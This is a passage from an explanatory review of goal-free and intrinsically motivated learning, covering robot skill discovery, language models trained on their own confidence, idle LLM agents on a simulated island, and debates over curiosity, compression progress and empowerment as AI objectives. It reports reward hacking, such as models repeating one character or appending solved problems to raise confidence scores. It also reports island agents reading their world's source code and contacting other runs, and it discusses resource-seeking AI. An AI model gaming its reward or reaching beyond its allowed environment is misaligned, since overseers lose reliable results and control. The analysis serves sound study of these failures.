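Winning is an extrinsic reward, so these robots did have a stated goal, but nobody specified which skills they should learn. Rho and colleagues describe game rules as lightweight guidance, but the boxing reward has eleven entries, including rewards for facing and approaching the opponent and penalties for bending joints too far. The game also limits which skills the robots learn. Rho and colleagues note that a boxer is unlikely to learn to handle small objects.

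### Human choices inside an unsupervised method

Even methods that researchers call unsupervised can contain a lot of human judgement. Cui, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning*, trained a four-legged robot to perform 100 skills with a reward based on DIAYN, then ran the result on a real machine. There was no task reward, but there were six penalties:

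| Penalty on | Amount | What it discourages |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical velocity | 2.0 × velocity² | Jumping and bouncing |
| Body rotation, except turning left or right | 0.05 × rotation speed² | Flips, rolls and rocking |
| Torque | 0.00001 × torque² | Straining the motors |
| Joint acceleration | 0.00000025 × acceleration² | Jerky movements |
| Change of action | 0.01 × change² | Trembling |
| Collisions | 1 each | Knocking parts of the body against things |

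With 100 skills, the skill reward can't exceed ln 100, or 4.6. A robot that leaves the ground at 1.5 metres per second, enough to rise about 11 centimetres, receives a penalty of 4.5 at that moment. The penalty for rolling over once a second is about 2. These two penalties make jumping and rolling poor choices, however recognisable they are. The torque penalty is much smaller, only 0.012 for a torque of 10 newton-metres in all 12 joints, so it discourages wasted effort without excluding any particular movement.

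Cui and colleagues also chose what information the discriminators received. When a single discriminator received everything, including joint angles, most skills consisted of standing still in different poses. The researchers replaced it with three, which received data on the body's velocities, its tilt and its joints respectively, and averaged their rewards. If a skill can be recognised only from the joints, and the other two discriminators do no better than chance, the reward is a third of 4.6, or about 1.5. To get a higher reward, the robot must also tilt or move in a recognisable way. None of the three discriminators receives the robot's location, so the reward doesn't encourage skills such as going to a particular corner.

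This raised coverage of the possible velocities and tilts to 58.7 per cent. The single discriminator that saw everything reached 22.2 per cent, and the best single-discriminator version, which saw velocities and tilt but no joints, reached 49.6 per cent. The measure ignores joint angles, so a robot gets little credit for learning many different poses. This reflects a preference, though a reasonable one for someone who wants a robot to walk. All the versions used the same penalties, so the comparison doesn't show what the robot would have done without them.

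### How much guidance is enough

In one reading of this work, the intrinsic reward produces varied behaviour and people judge which behaviour is valuable. The clearest evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who tested each part separately. An existing model that matches images to text compared each view of the cheetah with two phrases, one for standing normally and one for flipping over. If the view matched the flipping phrase better, the agent received no METRA reward for that step.

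With METRA alone, the cheetah moved widely and flipped often. When the image model's score was the whole reward, the cheetah held static postures and hardly went anywhere. With both, it covered about as much ground as with METRA alone and rarely flipped. The researchers then corrupted the score by reversing it at random. When they reversed it half the time, it carried no information about posture. The cheetah flipped more, but its coverage fell only from 29 to 26.7. In this case, the range of movement came almost entirely from the intrinsic reward, and the image model's score determined the style.

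The division is less clear in other work. Rho and colleagues argue that the recognisability bonus in their games mostly links behaviours to codes, while competition determines which behaviours appear. If they are right, the guidance also supplies much of the variety. The humanoid with 69 joint controls also suggests this, since training it for variety without recordings produced only flailing.

Another reading is that a little guidance is enough, so most of the behaviour still arises without a stated goal. Luan and colleagues' results with an ant partly support this. The ant scored 1,333 for avoiding the south with 40 labels, 1,036 with 20 and 801 with 10, compared with −1,426 for METRA. But in another test, where the ant had to avoid a hole, METRA scored 1,179 without guidance, while COLLIE scored 1,149 with 40 labels, 830 with 20 and 766 with 10. A few labels can evidently be worse than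 none, perhaps because the agent also avoids safe ground near a bad example.

Counting labels also understates what people contribute. Twenty recordings of human movement contain a lot of information about balance and timing, and six penalties used to train a robot dog reflect what engineers already know about walking. How much guidance an agent needs seems to depend on what it would do without it. An ant that already walks needs very little to keep it out of half a plane, while a humanoid that only twitches needs to be shown what walking looks like.

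How well human judgement guides an agent also depends on whether people can express what they want. Yang and colleagues replaced the image model with hand-written scores. Scoring safe ground 1 and hazardous ground 0 worked better than the image model, but a score that rewarded running and penalised flipping left the cheetah almost motionless.

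## 2025 and 2026: language models without an external reward or a task

A language model absorbs much human judgement from its training text before anyone gives it a reward. Most of the agents described so far started from random weights and had to discover even how to move, but a language model can already write essays, programs and stories. Researchers have removed external guidance from such models in two ways. Some keep training a model on problems but reward it for its own confidence instead of for correct answers. Others run a finished model without further training or a task.

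### Rewarding a model for confidence

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, then picks a token. Developers often improve a model's reasoning by rewarding it for solving problems correctly, which requires someone to supply the answers.

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Without External Rewards*, did without the answers. Their method, Intuitor, uses internal feedback, a training reward computed from the model's own outputs:

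1. The model writes several answers to a maths problem, seven in the main experiments.
2. The program calculates how confident the model was while writing each one, a score called self-certainty.
3. Training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely, and those below it less likely.
4. A penalty discourages the model from drifting far from its original behaviour.

Self-certainty measures how far the model's probabilities are from treating all tokens alike:

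self-certainty = −(1 / nV) Σᵢ Σⱼ log(V × pᵢⱼ)

Here n is the number of tokens in the answer, V is the size of the vocabulary, and pᵢⱼ is the probability the model gave to token j at position i. Suppose the vocabulary had only four tokens. If the model gives each a probability of 0.25, the score at that position is 0. With probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, it is 0.43, and with 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, it is 2.08. The score is the same whether the favoured token is right or wrong.

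Zhao and colleagues trained several small models on 7,500 maths problems and compared Intuitor with the usual reward for correct answers. For Qwen2.5-3B, a model with about 3 billion weights, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Test | Before training | Rewarded for correct answers | Rewarded for self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 54.4 | 63.6 | 61.2 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 67.3 | 82.6 | 79.2 |
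| LiveCodeBench (writing programs) | 9.3 | 8.5 | 15.3 |
| CRUXEval-O (predicting a program's output) | 23.6 | 34.1 | 41.6 |

The model trained with the confidence reward did nearly as well in maths as the one trained with a reward that used the answers. It did better in programming, which neither model was trained on. It tended to explain its reasoning before writing any code, which may have helped.

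The programming result did not hold for every model. Two larger Qwen models and models from two other families scored within about one percentage point on LiveCodeBench whichever of the two rewards they were trained with. The result also depended on the strength of the penalty for drifting. Without the penalty, the 3-billion-weight model scored 8.1 per cent instead of 15.3, though its maths scores hardly changed.

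A smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, answered 0.2 per cent of the school maths problems correctly before training, because it often replied to chat-style questions with repetitive nonsense. After training on its own confidence, it answered 71.1 per cent correctly. The confidence score contains no maths, so the model must already have been able to do most of the maths and learned to produce it in the required form. On MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test that kept its original question format, the model improved only from 29.7 to 31.0 per cent.

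### Why confidence can end in one repeated character

Other researchers have tried rewarding low entropy instead. This reward is highest when the model is certain of every next token, which it can achieve without solving anything. For example, it can repeat a single character, because after 20 in a row a language model will usually predict another.

Zhao and colleagues tried this reward on the 1.5-billion-weight model, which already gave some repetitive answers. Repetitive answers have low entropy, so they score above their group's average and training makes them more common. After a few updates, the model wrote the same character in reply to every question. Once the answers in a group are alike, they receive the same score, and comparing them gives the model no further training signal. The noisy-TV failure is the opposite case, where an agent maximises its reward by watching something it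 can never predict.

Small changes in how the program measures confidence lead to different failures. One reward is the logarithm of the probability of the whole answer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the reward is −1.05 for an answer of 10 tokens and −10.5 for one of 100, so it favours short answers. In one experiment, the model's answers quickly shrank and its accuracy collapsed. Dividing the reward by the answer's length removed that bias, but another model learned to raise its score by writing overlong answers.

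Self-certainty was more robust, but a model could still exploit it. In one run, a frozen copy of the original model scored the answers. After about 100 updates, the model being trained learned to add a second, already solved problem to the end of each answer, which raised its confidence score while its accuracy collapsed. This did not happen when the current version of the model did the scoring, and Zhao and colleagues concluded that updating the scorer prevents such exploitation.

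### Early gains and later decline

Later experiments cast doubt on that conclusion. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, trained models with three kinds of internal feedback: self-certainty, the entropy of each token, and the average log-probability of the answer. They showed that all three reduce the entropy of the model's outputs, although two of the proofs assume a much simpler model than a neural network. With self-certainty, the percentages correct on MATH500 were:

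| Model | Start | 20 steps | 40 steps | 60 steps | 80 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4 | 58.3 | 52.6 | 49.6 | 45.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.7 | 62.1 | 57.1 | 56.3 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6 | 62.1 | 59.1 | 53.4 | 49.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.2 | 63.0 | 64.6 | 65.6 | 67.0 |

The first two models improved for about 20 steps and then became worse than at the start. The third, which had already been trained to follow instructions, got worse from the beginning. The fourth had been trained on a large amount of maths and kept improving. Zhao and colleagues had trained Qwen2.5-3B for only 58 steps, with updates that shrank over time, which may be why they saw no decline.

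The early peak is common but not universal, and the type of feedback also matters. Qwen3-4B declined with the self-certainty reward, but with the token-entropy reward its MATH500 score rose from 59.1 to 79.8 per cent over 60 steps.

Zhang and colleagues checked where the early gains came from by separating correct answers from correctly formatted ones. At the start, Qwen2.5-3B gave 291 correct answers out of 496, 260 of them in the required format. After 20 steps, it gave 289 correct answers, 288 of them in the required format, so nearly all of the improvement was in formatting. After 40 steps, the number of correct answers had fallen to 261, according to the paper's breakdown. The paper's text gives 235, apparently because two columns are swapped.

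Qwen3-1.7B's answers to one polynomial division problem show both the benefit and the harm of this training. Before training, the model found the right remainder, −13x + 3, but kept rechecking it until it ran out of space. After 40 steps, it gave the right answer briefly. After 80, it made a mistake in the last line of arithmetic and answered −5x + 3 without checking. Words such as "but", "wait" and "maybe", which often introduce a second thought, became rarer during training. More confidence helps a model that rechecks too much, but it mostly makes a model that already answers promptly less likely to catch its errors.

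### Selective feedback

In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) reported an even sharper decline when they trained Qwen3-1.7B with Intuitor. Between steps 30 and 80, the model's average self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5 while its accuracy on held-out maths problems fell from 73.4 per cent to zero. The self-certainty scores came from the current version of the model throughout, so updating the scorer did not prevent the decline.

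One reason may be that an average doesn't show how confidence varies within an answer. A model can assign very high confidence to routine phrases and low confidence to the step that matters. Lu and colleagues found that confidence became more uneven within answers as training went on. Rewarding confidence only in the most certain tenth of the tokens brought fast early gains followed by a steep fall, while rewarding it only in the least certain tenth preserved more of the improvement.

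Their repair requires an answer to be more confident than its rivals across most of the range:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and the program ignores any that are too short, with a threshold of 550 tokens.
2. For each remaining answer, the program ranks the tokens from most to least certain and averages the scores in ten windows spread along the ranking.
3. One answer beats another if it has the higher average in at least eight of the ten windows.
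4. An answer that beats at least three quarters of the others earns a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0.
5. If all the answers earn the same reward, the program skips that problem.

A huge lead in two windows could raise an answer's overall average above a rival's, but here it counts as only two votes. Lu and colleagues tested the method, called SIF, on three models. The average scores on 12 maths and science tests were:

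| Model | Before training | Intuitor, best version | SIF, final version | Rewarded for correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7 | 24.9 | 26.2 | 27.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0 | 34.5 | 39.2 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2 | 43.5 | 45.3 | 43.8 |

SIF did better than Intuitor with all three models, even though the comparison favoured Intuitor. The researchers picked Intuitor's best version by checking accuracy during training, but took SIF's figures from the end of training. With both Qwen models, SIF also did better than training with a reward for correct answers. Ignoring the answer key can't be an advantage in itself, so SIF probably benefited from other differences, such as leaving out uninformative groups. Discarding short answers alone didn't reproduce the gains.

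SIF slows the decline but does not stop it. One model's accuracy on its training problems fell from 75.2 per cent midway to 71.1 per cent at the end with SIF, and from 68.6 to 24.6 per cent with Intuitor. All three models were small, and the longest training runs in these studies were short by commercial standards.

### Where confidence is informative

All these methods reward the same thing whether the model is right or wrong. Suppose a model answers 12 to a problem in six tries out of ten and 14 in the other four, and is more confident when it answers 12. Training will make 12 more common, which improves the model if 12 is correct but makes it worse if the correct answer is 14.

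The method therefore needs a model whose confident answers are already more likely to be right. Zhao and colleagues found that their trained Qwen model was, on average, significantly more confident in its correct answers than in its incorrect ones. But when they tried Intuitor on a version of Llama that had not been trained to answer questions, its accuracy stayed close to zero. Incomplete questions also caused trouble, because the model could become more confident writing its own problem than answering one that had no answer.

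Even where the pattern exists, it can be weak. Early in training, the answers SIF kept were correct 65.3 per cent of the time, compared with 60.6 per cent for all answers. By the end, the difference had fallen from 4.7 percentage points to 2.2. As training makes the model confident about nearly everything, its confidence becomes less useful for telling which answers to trust.

In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, a model trained with Intuitor was asked to list the divisors of 284. It calculated that 284 ÷ 2 = 142 but left 142 off the list, then checked the incomplete list repeatedly. Its confidence in this answer was higher than an earlier version's confidence in its answer.

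Although the models trained without an answer key, people still selected the problems and wrote instructions to reason step by step. With Intuitor, someone also has to notice when accuracy starts to fall, which requires correct answers for at least a few problems.

### Models with nothing to do

In the experiments that follow, the model's weights don't change and the program computes no reward. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave six models from four companies a memory store and a way to message a human operator. The opening instructions included "You have no external task and can do what you want." Whenever a model finished writing, the program started it again with its previous text. Each model had three runs of ten such cycles.

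Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns:

| Model | Building projects | Studying itself | Philosophising |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The builders gave themselves a project and worked through it. One o3 agent studied how ants find routes by following scent trails, then invented an algorithm in which a second scent marks places to avoid. It wrote a program to test the idea. It had no way to run the program, but it found four bugs by reasoning through the code.

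The agents that studied themselves ran something like experiments. A Gemini agent predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator about predictability, but it began by reading its notes about itself. It then changed the experiment to predict only whether its next action would involve its own memory or the operator.

The agents that took up philosophy turned to their own nature almost immediately. One Opus agent started with the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after every plank has been replaced. It went on to theories of consciousness and ended by discussing whether its conversation with the operator was finite.

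Each model had only three runs, at low temperature settings, which reduce randomness in word choice and tend to make a model's runs similar. Grok still produced three different patterns at temperature zero. The setup also encouraged certain activities, since the instructions described an agent "designed for continuous exploration" and the agents could do little except write, remember and talk. The operator influenced them as well. When the Opus agent loosely connected its own situation to a theorem in logic, the operator challenged it, and the agent turned to more scientific theories.

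Some agents wrote about feelings such as satisfaction and curiosity. Szeider asked all six models to rate each agent's inner experience from 1 (none) to 10 (that of a mature human). Ratings of the same run differed by up to 8 points. GPT-5 rated its own runs 1 on average, while Gemini rated its own 8.3. Such ratings are poor evidence about what the agents experienced. Szeider thinks training on human writing is the most plausible explanation for the agents' behaviour.

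### Thirteen agents on an island

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave idle models something to act on. Thirteen agents, each called Eko, spent 30 hours alone on separate copies of a simulated island. Each agent was Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic language model, running inside a program intended for writing software. The island had platforms of different heights, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agents could walk, jump, stop, and pick up, place and throw things. They received a text description of every object's position, shape and colour, but no images.

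Every hour, the island reset to its original state and the agent's conversation started over. Only the agent's files remained: a diary, a file of knowledge and techniques, and any notes and programs the agent added.

The agents did many different things, though no instruction mentioned a particular activity. Eight of them reached the top of the Spire, the island's highest point, by stacking cubes or using the rock as a step. Four built towers at least ten cubes high. Agents also laid out letters, stars and constellations on the ground. Agent 9 used the ring as a basketball hoop and bowled the rock at ten cubes arranged as pins. After accidentally throwing the ring into the sea, it built a heart out of cubes as a memorial.

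Agents also set themselves rules that served no further purpose. One arranged eight cubes around a structure it called a cathedral and tried to circle it by jumping from cube to cube without touching the ground. Another celebrated a juggling record of 50 catches, then found that it had been picking the cube up again before the cube could fly. It cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules.

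Some of the activities were experiments. Agent 9 noticed that cubes went much higher when it threw them during a jump, and tested whether a cube inherits the thrower's speed. With the same gentle throw, a cube reached 8.8 units high when the agent was on the ground, 25.6 when it was rising in a jump, and 8.1 when it was falling. The lower height during a fall is expected if the cube inherits the agent's speed. But the agents could also accept an explanation too quickly. One concluded that the ring flew further than other objects because of its aerodynamics, although the simulation has no air.

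Some agents rested. After finishing a spiral galaxy of cubes, agent 9 wrote that it was resting on the galaxy's edge, and it answered each of the next few automatic messages with a single full stop. Agents 11 and 12 also spent some of their time doing nothing.

Cloos and colleagues argue that this behaviour meets criteria scholars use to recognise play in people and animals, namely self-made rules, repetition with variation, make-believe, and activity pursued for its own sake. A language model rated the transcripts on each criterion, and Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same company. These criteria concern behaviour, and the researchers leave open whether the agents enjoyed it.

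### Tests against inexperienced agents

The researchers then gave the 13 agents four goals, with an hour for each, and compared them with 13 agents whose memory files were still blank:

| Goal | After 30 hours on the island | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-cube towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the most was 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the most was 6 |
| Put objects on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
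| Throw a cube onto the Spire without climbing | 3 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar | Similar |

The world began with only 12 cubes, enough for two towers of five. To build more, an agent had to know that throwing the rock hard enough creates new cubes. Cloos and colleagues built this feature into the island for agents to find, and almost all the agents found it.

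Because the two groups used the same model with the same weights, any advantage had to come from the files. The researchers checked this by deleting every mention of one belief from an agent's files and running it five times on each goal:

- Without its notes on breaking the rock, agent 2 built two towers on average instead of six. Its other scores did not change.
- Agent 7 believed that stacking cubes by hand was unreliable and that it should throw them into place. Without this false belief, it built significantly taller towers.
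- Without its notes on throwing during a jump, agent 1 took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to get a cube onto the Spire. However, it placed more objects there when it was free to climb, probably because it went back to placing them by hand.

The jumping throw surprised the designers. An AI coding assistant had written the simulator's code and, without being asked, added a rule that thrown objects inherit speed. At least six agents discovered the jumping throw while pursuing their own activities.

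Early on, Agent 12 recorded that jumping lifted it only two centimetres, and it advised its future self not to waste time trying to climb. Jumping actually worked properly, but the agent never stepped onto a raised platform, either in its 30 hours or in the tests. It spent most of its time drawing figures on the ground instead, so its apparent preference for art may be partly due to this error.

These experiments show that agents gained useful knowledge from undirected activity, but not that it was a better way to learn than practising towards a goal. The inexperienced agents had no practice, and the researchers didn't test agents that had spent 30 hours on assigned tasks or had been asked to learn as much as possible about the island. All four tests also took place on the same island with the same objects.

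### How free of goals the island was

The agents received no score, but their instructions encouraged exploration. A file called SOUL.md said that Eko loved exploring and learning new things, and included the lines "You are naturally curious. You get bored easily." An agent that explored after reading this was arguably following instructions.

To test the file's influence, Cloos and colleagues ran five more Claude agents without it and with a much shorter opening prompt. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities. Five runs are too few to rule out a modest effect, and agents with the same range of activities could still divide their time differently. Still, the agents evidently didn't need the description of a curious character to behave in varied ways.

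The curious character wasn't sufficient either. Five agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five using Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had the full instructions, including that character, but both groups did much less. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents recorded building a tower, and none of the Kimi agents recorded laying a pattern on the ground. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time resting or organising their files. Each model ran inside its own company's coding program, so the difference may not be entirely due to the models. But Claude models of different sizes differed in how playful they were even when using the same program.

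Removing the file left other guidance in place. Every agent, including those in the reduced-prompt runs, received a blank knowledge file with suggestions to label entries as verified facts, mistakes or hypotheses, and to note what would confirm or refute each hypothesis. These suggestions may have encouraged both the experiments and the careful records that later proved useful.

Whenever an agent stopped, the researchers sent it the message "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." In earlier trials without hourly resets, agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into loops of doing nothing. The resets were therefore part of the reason the agents' activity stayed varied for 30 hours, and an agent left entirely to itself might have spent much of that time idle.

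Early agents also looked beyond the island when they could. Some read the source code that defined their world, and some found other agents' runs and began interacting with them. Others worked out from the surrounding folders that they were in an experiment and started writing notes about what it was testing. The researchers then restricted each agent to its own files and island.

Humans had also influenced the model long before the experiment. It had learned from human writing, including descriptions of bowling, basketball and constellations. Anthropic had then trained it to be a helpful assistant, and coding assistants in particular routinely make plans, test things and record results. None of the experiments removed these influences.

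### Familiar activities

Agents that start from random weights behaved very differently. A simulated humanoid rewarded for varied movement flailed its limbs separately, and a simulated ant rewarded for recognisable skills held slightly different poses. Those agents couldn't yet control their bodies, and their starting weights contained no information about what people do with theirs. The island agents had a ready-made command for walking to a chosen place, and one of them stood on the Spire within two hours.

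The agents also relied on human ideas about which differences matter. In 25 consecutive sessions, agent 12 checked its list of earlier drawings and drew something that wasn't on it, such as an anchor, a butterfly or an hourglass. This resembles novelty search, except that the agent looked for a new nameable thing rather than a new position in a maze. A reward for distinguishable arrangements would have been just as high if the agent had scattered twelve cubes in a new way each time. Researchers who use language models to judge which tasks are interesting rely on the same human sense of what counts as different.

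Cloos and colleagues argue that repeating memorised examples can't fully explain the behaviour, because the agents learned facts about a world that did not exist when the model was trained. This argument is convincing for the jumping throw, which not even the designers knew about, but less so for the choice of what to do. An agent could learn from experience how hard to roll the rock, but the triangular arrangement of ten pins was already in the model's training data.

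## 2009 to 2026: the dispute over whether curiosity can replace stated goals

The agents on the island had no task, but their model had learned from human writing what people do with free time. A bolder idea is that curiosity alone, or a drive for control, would lead an AI to things people value. Jürgen Schmidhuber and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about a version of this idea at a conference in 2009, and Elon Musk revived it in 2023 as a plan for making AI safe.

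### Science, art and jokes as compression

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, extended the idea of learning progress to most of what people do for its own sake. The agent stores everything it observes and keeps looking for a shorter description of it. For example, a record of many falling apples takes up a lot of space, but an agent that knows Newton's law of gravity can recalculate most of the record and store only the deviations. Einstein's theory then accounts for some of those deviations.

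The agent's reward is the number of bits that each improvement saves:

r = C(old compressor, history) − C(new compressor, history)

Here C is the number of bits needed to store both the history and the compressor. If the record of the apples takes 1,000,000 bits without the law and 300,000 with it, the reward for discovering the law is 700,000 bits. Both compressors must compress the same history, because otherwise the reward would also depend on how much the agent had just observed.

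Schmidhuber considers something beautiful to an observer who can describe it briefly, and interesting while that description is still getting shorter. A dark room is boring because there is nothing left to compress, and static is boring because nobody can compress it. A good song is unfamiliar enough to contain a new pattern but familiar enough for the listener to find it. Art and jokes combine familiar things so that the whole is easier to describe than the separate parts. Schmidhuber attributes his own "idiotic grin" while learning to juggle to the same kind of progress.

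The evidence about people was largely anecdotal, and Schmidhuber proposed experiments to test whether enjoyment peaks when predictions are improving fastest. The New Atlantis (2009), reporting on his talk at that year's Singularity Summit, objected that much creative work adds complexity instead of removing it. It argued that even if simple equations lie behind a Jackson Pollock painting, people admire the painting and not the equations. *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) added that people also like rewards that don't satisfy them too soon, and often prefer these to faster compression progress.

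These objections concern human psychology. A theory of why people enjoy science could be correct without being a good design for an AI, but Schmidhuber sometimes made both claims. In *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007), he proposed that intelligent agents "function or should function" in this way. In *Unforeseen maximum*, Yudkowsky describes the 2009 talk as proposing compression progress as the best and most moral utility function for an AI, meaning the score it should try to maximize. The New Atlantis's account covers only the explanation of human intelligence.

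### The encryption device

During the questions after the talk, Yudkowsky, who works on the risks of advanced AI, replied that science does help an agent compress its observations, but a certain kind of device would help it more. The device encrypts a very regular stream of data with a secret key, shows the agent the result, and later reveals the key. *AI Alignment*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's edited transcript of a talk Yudkowsky gave at Stanford University in 2016, repeats the reply.

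Suppose the device encrypts a million ones with a random 256-bit key. The result looks like a million coin tosses. Trying every key could take 2²⁵⁶ attempts, a number with 78 digits, so the agent has to store the stream as it is. When the key arrives, the agent can replace the stream with the key, a decryption program and an instruction to write a million ones. If all this takes 10,000 bits, the agent's reward is about 990,000. The device then repeats the process with a new key. The agent already has the decryption program, so its reward is now almost a million each time.

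The rewards from the second round onwards would be:

| What the agent observes | Reward for surprise (bits) | Reward for compression progress (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| A million plain ones | About 0 | About 0 |
| A million bits of static | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| A million encrypted ones, before the key | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| The 256-bit key | 256 | Almost 1,000,000 |

An agent rewarded for surprise doesn't need the device, because static gives it just as much reward. Rewarding learning progress instead removes the reward for static but not for the encrypted stream, which becomes learnable only once the key arrives. The agent's description of the stream then becomes much shorter, which is what the formula is meant to reward. Some methods score only new observations and never rescore old ones, but an agent using them could still get reward from a device that revealed the key halfway through the stream,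 if its model could use the key.

The agent would find it hard to earn more reward from any other data than from encrypted data. As in Bhaskara and Wang's calculation, most terms in the reward cancel over the agent's lifetime, leaving the total number of bits it needed to store the observations as they arrived, minus the number it needs to store the whole history at the end. The total reward therefore can't be much more than the number of bits its sensors deliver. Encrypted data comes close to this limit because each bit takes a full bit to store when it arrives and almost no space later. The agent would earn less from a telescope pointed at the sky, since some of that data is predictable from the start and some remains noise forever.

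The argument holds only if the device generates its keys where the agent can't observe them. Otherwise, the agent could decrypt the stream immediately. The agent's compressor must also have limited computing power, as all real compressors do and as Schmidhuber's theory assumes. An ideal compressor with unlimited time would find the pattern without the key, so revealing the key would earn it nothing.

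The same trick would soon bore a person, so it counts against the formula. The device can always generate another key, whereas a telephone directory eventually runs out of pages to learn. Yudkowsky calls such a case an unforeseen maximum. A designer thinks of several things an AI might do, sees that the highest-scoring one is good, and concludes that the AI will do it. Schmidhuber had compared art and science only with dark rooms and static, which scored lower. Yudkowsky suggests that people miss options like the device because they naturally search for things they would like.

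Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, now define interestingness as the progress an agent can expect to make. An agent can measure past progress only after doing the work, which is too late to help it decide what to work on. They proved, for an idealised setting, that expected progress falls exponentially with the time since the last breakthrough, and found the same trend in experiments with three simple computing systems. By this rule, an agent should soon give up on an encrypted stream with no key. But an agent that had already received several keys would have good reason to expect another, so the new definition doesn't obviously make the device less attractive.

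### The case against ambitious objectives

Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, who invented novelty search, argue that stated goals can fail badly too. Their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* extends the lesson of their deceptive maze to invention in general. They accept that an objective is useful when it is a step or two away, but they criticize ambitious objectives, which nobody yet knows how to reach.

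The stepping stones to such an objective seldom resemble it. Early electronic computers used vacuum tubes, but the people who developed the tubes weren't trying to build a computer. Someone in the nineteenth century who wanted a computer and funded inventions by how much they resembled one would have had little reason to fund work on vacuum tubes. Resemblance to the objective is a misleading measure of progress, so trying harder to increase it doesn't help. Collecting many different interesting things at least keeps some of the right stepping stones available.

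Stanley came across an example on Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which variations to keep. He bred a picture of a car from one that looked like an alien's face, and the alien's eyes became the car's wheels. If he had been looking for a car from the start, he would have had no reason to choose the face.

This is a strong argument against using a distant goal as a reward at every step, but it doesn't remove the need for human judgement. Somebody had to find the alien's face worth keeping and then recognise the car. Inventors, investors and customers make similar choices about technology, as the experimenters did in the maze. The historical examples also include only the stepping stones that led somewhere, and leave out the many other interesting things that led nowhere.

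The encryption device is less of a problem for this approach as long as people do the selecting, because a person can reject the second encrypted stream as more of the same. Once a program does the selecting, somebody has to tell it what counts as interesting. Lehman and his colleagues tried asking a language model in *OMNI*. Herrmann and Schmidhuber object that what a person would want to learn next may not be what an AI would learn most from. They want a system that improves without human filtering or lessons designed by researchers. Human taste could hold such a system back, but without it, nobody would reject the encryption device.

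### Control as an all-purpose drive

Klyubin and colleagues proposed empowerment, an agent's capacity to influence what it later observes, partly so that designers wouldn't need a new utility function for every case. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), Jacob Cannell applies the idea to advanced AI. Money, health, knowledge and influence help with nearly any long-term goal, so an agent can pursue them without knowing what it will eventually want. Curiosity follows from seeking empowerment, because an agent has to learn what its actions do before it can control anything.

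AI safety researchers call this overlap instrumental convergence, and many regard it as a danger. In Yudkowsky's analogy, a traveller starts with a ride to the airport whether the destination is Toronto or Tokyo, so wanting to reach the airport doesn't settle where to go next. An AI that gathers resources for itself may also take them from people. Cannell agrees that an AI maximising only its own empowerment would be dangerous. He proposes that it maximise people's empowerment instead, which wouldn't require it to learn in detail what they value.

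Cannell describes an early test by Franzmeyer and colleagues, in which an assistant agent was rewarded for increasing the number of states another agent, the leader, could reach. The assistant had no information about the leader's reward. It learned to open a door for the leader. If it planned far enough ahead, it also learned to get out of the way so the leader could reach a high reward at the end of a tunnel. With a shorter planning horizon, it blocked the tunnel because the leader had fewer places to go inside it. In a game of tag, these assistants protected the leader better than assistants trained directly for the task.

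Planning further ahead solves the problem if the tunnel leads to more options, but it may not help if the tunnel leads to something the leader simply wants. People often give up options, as when they spend money on a meal, make a promise or have a child. Cannell allows for this by saying "almost", since animals that cared only about empowerment would never mate. He expects the values that differ most from empowerment to be the most likely to change over time, and argues that building them permanently into an AI could be disastrous.

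Designers would also need to define empowerment more carefully than the original formula does. Cannell points out that anyone could gain control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency today by typing the right string of characters. Under a measure that counts every possible action, everyone already has this money, although nobody can work out what to type.

The proposal to maximise human empowerment also leaves the choice of goals to people, whereas in the original idea an agent maximises its own empowerment and needs someone to give it a goal. Leaving that choice to people is the proposal's main attraction, but designers still have to decide whose options count when people's options conflict.

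### The "maximally curious" AI

In July 2023, Musk said that his new company, xAI, would try to build an AI that was "maximally curious" and truth-seeking, and that this was the safest approach. Shin (2023), in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*, quotes his reason: "to a superintelligence, humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". He thought people were more interesting than all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system together. He also preferred making an AI curious to programming morality into it, because the latter would raise the question of whose morality to use.

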